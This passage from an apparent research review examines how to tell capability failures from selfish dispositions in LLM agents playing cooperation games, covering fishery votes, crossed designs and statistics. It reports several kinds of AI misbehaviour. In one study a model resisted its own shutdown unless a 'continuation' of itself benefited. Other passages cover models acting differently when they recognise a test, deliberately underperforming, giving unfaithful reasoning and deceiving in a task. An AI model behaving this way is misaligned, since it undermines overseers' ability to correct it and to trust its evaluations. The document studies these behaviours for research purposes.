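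The agents did propose removing members. Across all versions, 16.9% of proposed laws had a preview that named someone to be removed, while 46.6% were catch limits and 29.5% were welfare measures. But only 1.6% of the removal proposals passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits.

#### Did the voters understand the law?

Rehm took a conservation law from one of the games and varied when it would remove an agent. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, 8.3% of voters approved the law. When the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview didn't show it, 54.7% approved.

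Most voters evidently understood that they were approving a delayed removal. Two-thirds of them described it in their own words when explaining their votes. When voters saw the program's full source code instead of the summary, 80% described it, and the delayed version was still far more popular than the immediate one. By comparison, only 2.7% of explanations appeared to mention a removal when the law was a harmless version.

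Selfishness doesn't explain the votes well either. In the harshest version, agents that a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and agents it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time. A selfish agent that would be spared should often vote for the law, because it would then have fewer rivals for the fish. When Rehm gave groups a shared reserve of 100 tons, 27.5% of the groups avoided starvation, nearly always by sharing the reserve and keeping all five members. So the agents could agree to help each other when nobody had to be removed.

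The agents still showed some self-interest. In seven of the eight models, they were less willing to approve their own proposal if its preview named them than if it named someone else. An agent spared today might also oppose a law that could remove it later. Rejecting some of the laws may also have been the right choice. Of 118 proposals with named victims in the harshest version, 91 would have removed two or more members, although a full lake could feed four. Overfishing may have made it necessary to remove more members, but some agents may also have miscalculated when writing their proposals.

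A delayed removal also differs from an immediate one because the crisis that triggers it may never come. In Rehm's separate test of the name's effect, an immediate removal passed 15.0% of the time when the preview said only that one agent would go, and 9.3% when it named the agent. Timing therefore mattered much more than the name.

The agents' willingness to make sacrifices also depended on the wording. In a separate test with a law that removed one agent, voters facing the harshest conditions approved their own removal 34% of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Telling voters that removal required proof of wrongdoing and a prior warning reduced support for removing someone else by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the removed agent wouldn't survive reduced it by only 10.

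Voting no may therefore have expressed a reluctance to expel someone, or a concern about fair procedure, even if it meant the group wouldn't survive. The agents knew how to reduce the group's demand for fish, and many of those who voted no would have benefited from reducing it. Improving the agents' arithmetic wouldn't remove that reluctance, and a penalty for selfishness would target the wrong motive.

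### Was the earlier cooperation a mistake?

If a model cooperates less after it learns to reason better, the training may have made it more selfish, or the model may have been selfish all along and cooperated only because it misunderstood the payoffs. People in public goods games also look generous when they misunderstand the payoffs.

Llama-3.3-70B's explanations in *Corrupted by Reasoning* give this argument some support. One agent explained that it gave all 20 tokens to maximise the project's earnings and, through them, its own. In a group of seven, it would get only 4.6 of those tokens back. GPT-4o found appeals to higher payoffs in 84.5% of the cooperative agents' explanations for their contributions. When the researchers varied the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.5, Llama-3.3-70B gave about 94% of its tokens each time, so the return seems to have had little effect on how much it gave.

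But its explanation also mentioned the rewards it might receive from other members, and in that group a generous agent could get back what it gave. GPT-4o also found arguments for cooperation in 91.5% of the cooperative agents' explanations. The agents may have wanted to help the group and believed that this would benefit them too.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't consistently reduce its cooperation, as it should if better reasoning exposes selfishness. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini gave more at higher effort. In the study of 38 games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. In Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All of the successful groups removed members, so the models had become more willing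 to make or impose sacrifices for the group. But groups running on Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted about three rounds with extended reasoning and ten without it.

These comparisons are weak evidence that reasoning itself uncovers a selfish preference. The gap between o1-mini and the ordinary models could instead come from other differences in training, or from a tendency to treat the game as a problem with a textbook answer.

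Researchers could test this more directly by telling Llama-3.3-70B exactly what it gets back for each token it gives, then having it play in a group without rewards or punishments, where it can't earn back what it gives. If it stopped giving, its earlier generosity probably depended on the mistake; if it still gave, the mistake mattered less. o1-mini could play the same game with an instruction to maximise the group's total earnings. If it gave everything, it may have free-ridden earlier because the prompt didn't specify whose earnings mattered.

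## How do the checks combine into a diagnosis?

An experimenter should start with the logs that already exist, then question the agent, and only then run new games, because a fault that an easy check would find can make the result of a more laborious one meaningless. For example, if a parser misread half of an agent's moves, testing the agent with twenty sets of payoffs will reveal little about its motives.

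The table lists the checks from cheapest to most expensive, each with a result that would point toward disposition.

| Check | Result | What this makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw replies and count default actions | The recorded moves match the replies, and defaults are rare | The harness caused the outcome | Misunderstanding, forgetting, distrust, selfishness |
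| Ask comprehension questions | The agent answers correctly | It lacked the knowledge | It didn't use what it knew; distrust; selfishness |
| Let one agent run the whole game | It gets a good result | It misunderstands how the resource works | Trouble dividing the resource; distrust; selfishness |
| Add tools for calculation and memory | The agents use them correctly and still fail | Arithmetic errors, forgetting | A misread goal; distrust; selfishness |
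| Instruct the agents to cooperate | They now succeed | They lacked the ability, unless the instruction contained the solution | A misread goal; distrust; selfishness |
| Vary the incentives | Defection rises with the gain from defecting | A fixed habit, random choice | A consistent mistake about the payoffs; distrust; selfishness |

Selfishness stays in the last column throughout because none of these checks proves it. The experimenter infers it by eliminating other explanations, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the list of alternatives. Distrust is the hardest alternative to eliminate. One way is to play a single round in which the agent can see that its partners have already cooperated. If the agent understands this and still defects, it isn't defecting to protect itself.

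Results that suggest a capability failure need the same care, since an agent may fail a comprehension check only because of how the check is worded. Van Duijn and colleagues separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on one occasion. They note that even if a model can't answer in the required format, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show the ability.

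### Counting inaction separately

While reading the replies, the experimenter can sort the moves into cooperative, uncooperative and neither. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* with agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments when the next action could cause harm, such as paying for a subscription without permission, and scored each agent's action as safe, unsafe or useless.

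AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time but took the safe action only 19.0% of the time. In 71.5% of cases, it avoided the unsafe action but did nothing useful. MobileAgent 3.5 avoided the unsafe action only 65.2% of the time, but it took the safe action almost as often as AutoGLM 9B did, at 15.9%. A score that counted only harm would have made AutoGLM 9B look far more careful than MobileAgent 3.5.

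In a fishery, a default catch of zero has the same effect. Tang and colleagues also tested whether useless actions came from a lack of ability. When they removed the visual input, the agents more often failed to act, as expected if the failures came from not understanding the screen. A cooperation study could hide part of the history and see whether the "neither" group grows.

### Why changed incentives can be hard to interpret

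Varying the incentives comes last because it needs many games and some results can support one conclusion but not its opposite. Perrault and Wilder described another model to GPT-5.6 Sol as either its "continuation" or its "fork" and kept the rest of the wording the same. The choice of word shouldn't affect what GPT-5.6 Sol could gain from cooperating, so any difference in behaviour suggests that it valued the two partners differently.

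GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would receive them. If it had treated the continuation and the fork alike, Perrault and Wilder could not have concluded anything, because it might have cared equally about both or about neither.

Telling a model that its partner has similar goals should make helping the partner more useful to the model. If its behaviour didn't change, that would count against a strategic motive. But if the model became more generous, it might be because it saw the partner as more useful or because it cared about the partner more.

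### Crossing tools with an instruction

An experimenter who gives agents tools in one test and an instruction to cooperate in another will miss cases where the agents need both. A crossed design tests all four combinations. In the invented results below, success means a shared lake lasts a year.

| Pattern | Neither | Tools only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 30% | 35% | 80% | 95% |
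| Capability | 30% | 75% | 40% | 95% |
| Both needed | 30% | 32% | 33% | 90% |

In the disposition pattern, the instruction adds 50 percentage points without the tools and 60 with them. The tools add only 5 points without the instruction and 15 with it. The agents could mostly preserve the lake already and did so once the prompt told them to.

In the capability pattern, the tools add 45 points without the instruction and 55 with it. The instruction adds only 10 points without the tools and 20 with them. These agents were probably already trying to preserve the lake but couldn't work out how.

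When agents need both the tools and the instruction, the tools alone add 2 points and the instruction alone adds 3, but together they add 60. Agents that want to catch as many fish as possible won't use a calculator to conserve them, and agents that do want to conserve them will still empty the lake by mistake if they can't calculate.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other:

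interaction = both − tools only − instruction only + neither

This is 10 points for the disposition pattern (95 − 35 − 80 + 30) and also 10 for the capability pattern. When both are needed, it is 55 (90 − 32 − 33 + 30), so nearly all of the 60-point gain comes from the combination.

In that case, it makes no sense to ask what share of the failure was due to capability. The tools account for 2 of the 60 points (3%) if the experimenter adds them first, and 57 points (95%) if the experimenter adds them after the instruction. The average, 49%, is misleading because tools alone would not solve half the problem. In the capability pattern, the tools account for 69% or 85% of the gain, depending on the order, so "mostly capability" is a fair summary.

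Large interactions also occur in real experiments. In a study by Han and colleagues, payoff size on its own explained 4.3% of the variation in average cooperation rates, while differences between models in how payoff size affected them explained 19.1%. A single figure for "the effect of payoff size" would therefore leave out most of the variation related to payoff size.

The four rates might also all stay near 30%. In that case, the agents may be distrusting one another, ignoring the instruction or not using the tools, and the experimenter has to go back to the logs.

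#### A real case that needs both tests

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports results from part of such a design. Six players each had 40 units and could pay into a shared pool to avoid a possible disaster. Grok 4.20 often kept paying after the pool had reached its target. When its five partners always paid the maximum, it wasted an average of 16.2 units per game this way. The prompt didn't show the pool's total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these payments, according to the paper.

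The experimenters also stated in some prompts that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. When there was no risk of disaster, this statement lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment from 18.0 units to 0.3, but Grok 4.20's only from 39.8 to 36.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 could evidently keep its money when the goal was clear.

A tool that displayed the total would show whether Grok 4.20 had lost count. But losing count couldn't explain the payments at zero risk, where paying is a waste whatever the pool contains. A habit of paying, or a failure to see what zero risk implies, would explain those better.

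The paper did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so it can't separate the effect of stating any goal from the effect of stating a selfish one. A crossed design can include both instructions. If agents follow whichever goal the prompt states, their original behaviour may have come from an unclear prompt and is weak evidence of a preference.

### How many runs are enough?

If the lake survives in three of five runs, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%.

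These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider it too cautious and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. The Wilson interval for three successes in five is 23% to 88%, still too wide to be much use.

The usual textbook formula is worse. For an observed rate p in n runs, it gives

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

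For three successes in five, the formula gives a 95% interval of 17% to 103%. For five in five, it gives 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval for five in five is 57% to 100%. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations.

A small experiment can detect a very large effect. Suppose the lake survives in none of five runs without a tool and in all five runs with it. If the tool made no difference, the chance that all five successes would fall in the runs with the tool is 1 in 252. But if the lake survives in two of five runs without the tool and four of five with it, a difference at least that large in the tool's favour would occur by luck about a quarter of the time.

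Interactions need more runs because they combine the noise from four conditions. A rough margin of error for the pattern where both changes are needed is

1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68 + 0.33 × 0.67 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n)

With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error is 17 points, so an interaction of 55 points is clear. With five runs, the margin is about 75 points, and the experimenter couldn't tell this pattern from one with no interaction. The disposition pattern has an interaction of 10 points, and just reducing the margin to that size would take about 250 runs per condition.

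*Cooperation Without Adaptation* treats the whole game as the unit of analysis, because one early mistake can affect everything that follows in a run. Five fishermen making twelve monthly decisions in each of five runs thus produce 300 decisions but only five observations. The paper also warns that ten identical games don't prove that a model will always behave that way.

An average can hide how few runs it is based on. Liu and colleagues report that in one game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 66.6% of the time when it answered without written reasoning and had a record of 80 past rounds. The standard deviation was 46.9 points over three runs. Two runs of almost complete cooperation and one with almost none would give these numbers, and in that case the model would not have cooperated about two-thirds of the time in any run.

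### What can defeat the diagnosis?

Even with enough runs, an agent's explanation for a move may leave out the real cause. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and how they relate. Models' explanations often don't meet this standard. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint said so in only 1–20% of cases. A model that leaves out a hint might also leave out what it gains by breaking a promise.

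*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) goes beyond reading the explanation by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measuring how this changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. In one of its games, a model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for 23. It may have planned this from the start or worked out only in round eight that defecting had a higher payoff.

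If deleting "my partner will probably defect" from the agent's reasoning made defection less likely, distrust was probably part of the cause. If the deletion changed nothing, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or another sentence may have made the same point. The method also requires the full reasoning, which many providers of closed models don't share.

#### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes became more likely to misbehave when researchers steered it away from saying that it was being tested.

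A model that doesn't mention being evaluated may still know that it is. Perrault and Wilder told models in one condition that they were in an evaluation, but GLM 5.3 mentioned this in only 46% of its responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test or simulation in just four of 400 responses across all conditions.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always change the result, though. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, and those that said they suspected a test were about as likely to deceive as the others. But the researchers didn't control which agents became suspicious, and some that said nothing may also have suspected a test.

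*Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses realistic tasks to reduce this problem, as well as role-play and ambiguous instructions. An experimenter who sees the same behaviour in both an obvious game and a realistic task has less reason to blame the test setting.

A model might also underperform on purpose, for example by failing a comprehension check so that its later defection looks like confusion. A score well below chance would be one warning sign. A model that guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions will get two or fewer right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so a score that low suggests that it knows the answers and is avoiding them. But a shared misconception can also produce scores below chance, as seems to have happened when people answered questions about the public goods game. Paying for correct answers would help if the model responds to the payment.

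#### Mistakes that always favour the agent

Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the agent that makes them. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in its accounts and 17 of them are in its own favour. If each error were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more of the 20 would favour the agent about once in 800 attempts.

This still doesn't prove intent, because some mistakes can go only one way. An agent that forgets how many fish it has already caught will always take too many. To test for this, the experimenter can have the agent track both what it owes and what it is owed. Poor memory is a good explanation if the agent forgets both equally often, but if it forgets only its own debts, the errors serve its interests.

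Even then, the agent may not be breaking its agreements knowingly. Training could have rewarded a habit of resolving uncertainty in its own favour. A shared ledger of debts would help distinguish this habit from deliberate avoidance. An agent with the habit should pay once it sees the debt, while one that wants to avoid paying may find another excuse.

### Should researchers measure agents' properties instead?

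In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma are unlikely to help. She makes four objections:

- Simple games don't represent real situations well, while in complex ones it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Current models respond strongly to wording, and they have probably read about the classic games in training.
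- Many models aren't good enough at pursuing goals for their choices to show strategic intent, so cooperation that comes from incompetence may give false reassurance.
- Models may recognise an artificial game as a test.

The objection about incompetence is weaker for some recent models. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections are hard to explain unless the model has some strategic understanding. The other objections also apply to a crossed design, which can show why agents emptied a particular lake but not whether they would also use up a company's computing budget.

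Tilli proposes studying one property of an agent at a time, across many tasks. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has that property and, separately, how the property affects interactions between agents. She sorts the properties into five groups. The table gives an example question from each group. The last column, which isn't part of her proposal, adds a capability failure that could distort the answer.

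| Group | Example question | Possible capability failure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Does the agent prefer to end up better off than others? | It misreads the goal as winning |
| Modelling itself and others | Can it predict how others will respond? | It misreads the history and expects betrayal |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep its commitments even at a cost? | It forgets what it promised |
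| Norms | Does it follow the norms it has identified? | It doesn't realise that a norm applies |
| Strategy | Does it look for changes that would benefit someone and harm nobody? | It can't calculate who would benefit |

Measuring properties therefore doesn't remove the need for the earlier checks. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that strategic incompetence may affect measurements of other properties.

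Tilli cites a 2025 study by Oesterheld and colleagues of models' decision-theoretic abilities as an example of measuring a property directly. A test of decision-making can score competence and attitude separately with two kinds of question. "Which move earns a selfish player the most?" has a correct answer, while "Which move would you choose?" doesn't. An agent that answers the first correctly and says it would choose a different move has shown that it understands the selfish option, although its stated choice may not match what it would do in play.

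Tilli still thinks simulated games are useful for testing predictions about agents whose properties researchers have already measured. She admits that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define those properties and to any they overlook. If agents that had scored well on keeping promises, trusting others and calculating catches still emptied the lake, researchers would have to look for a property they hadn't measured.
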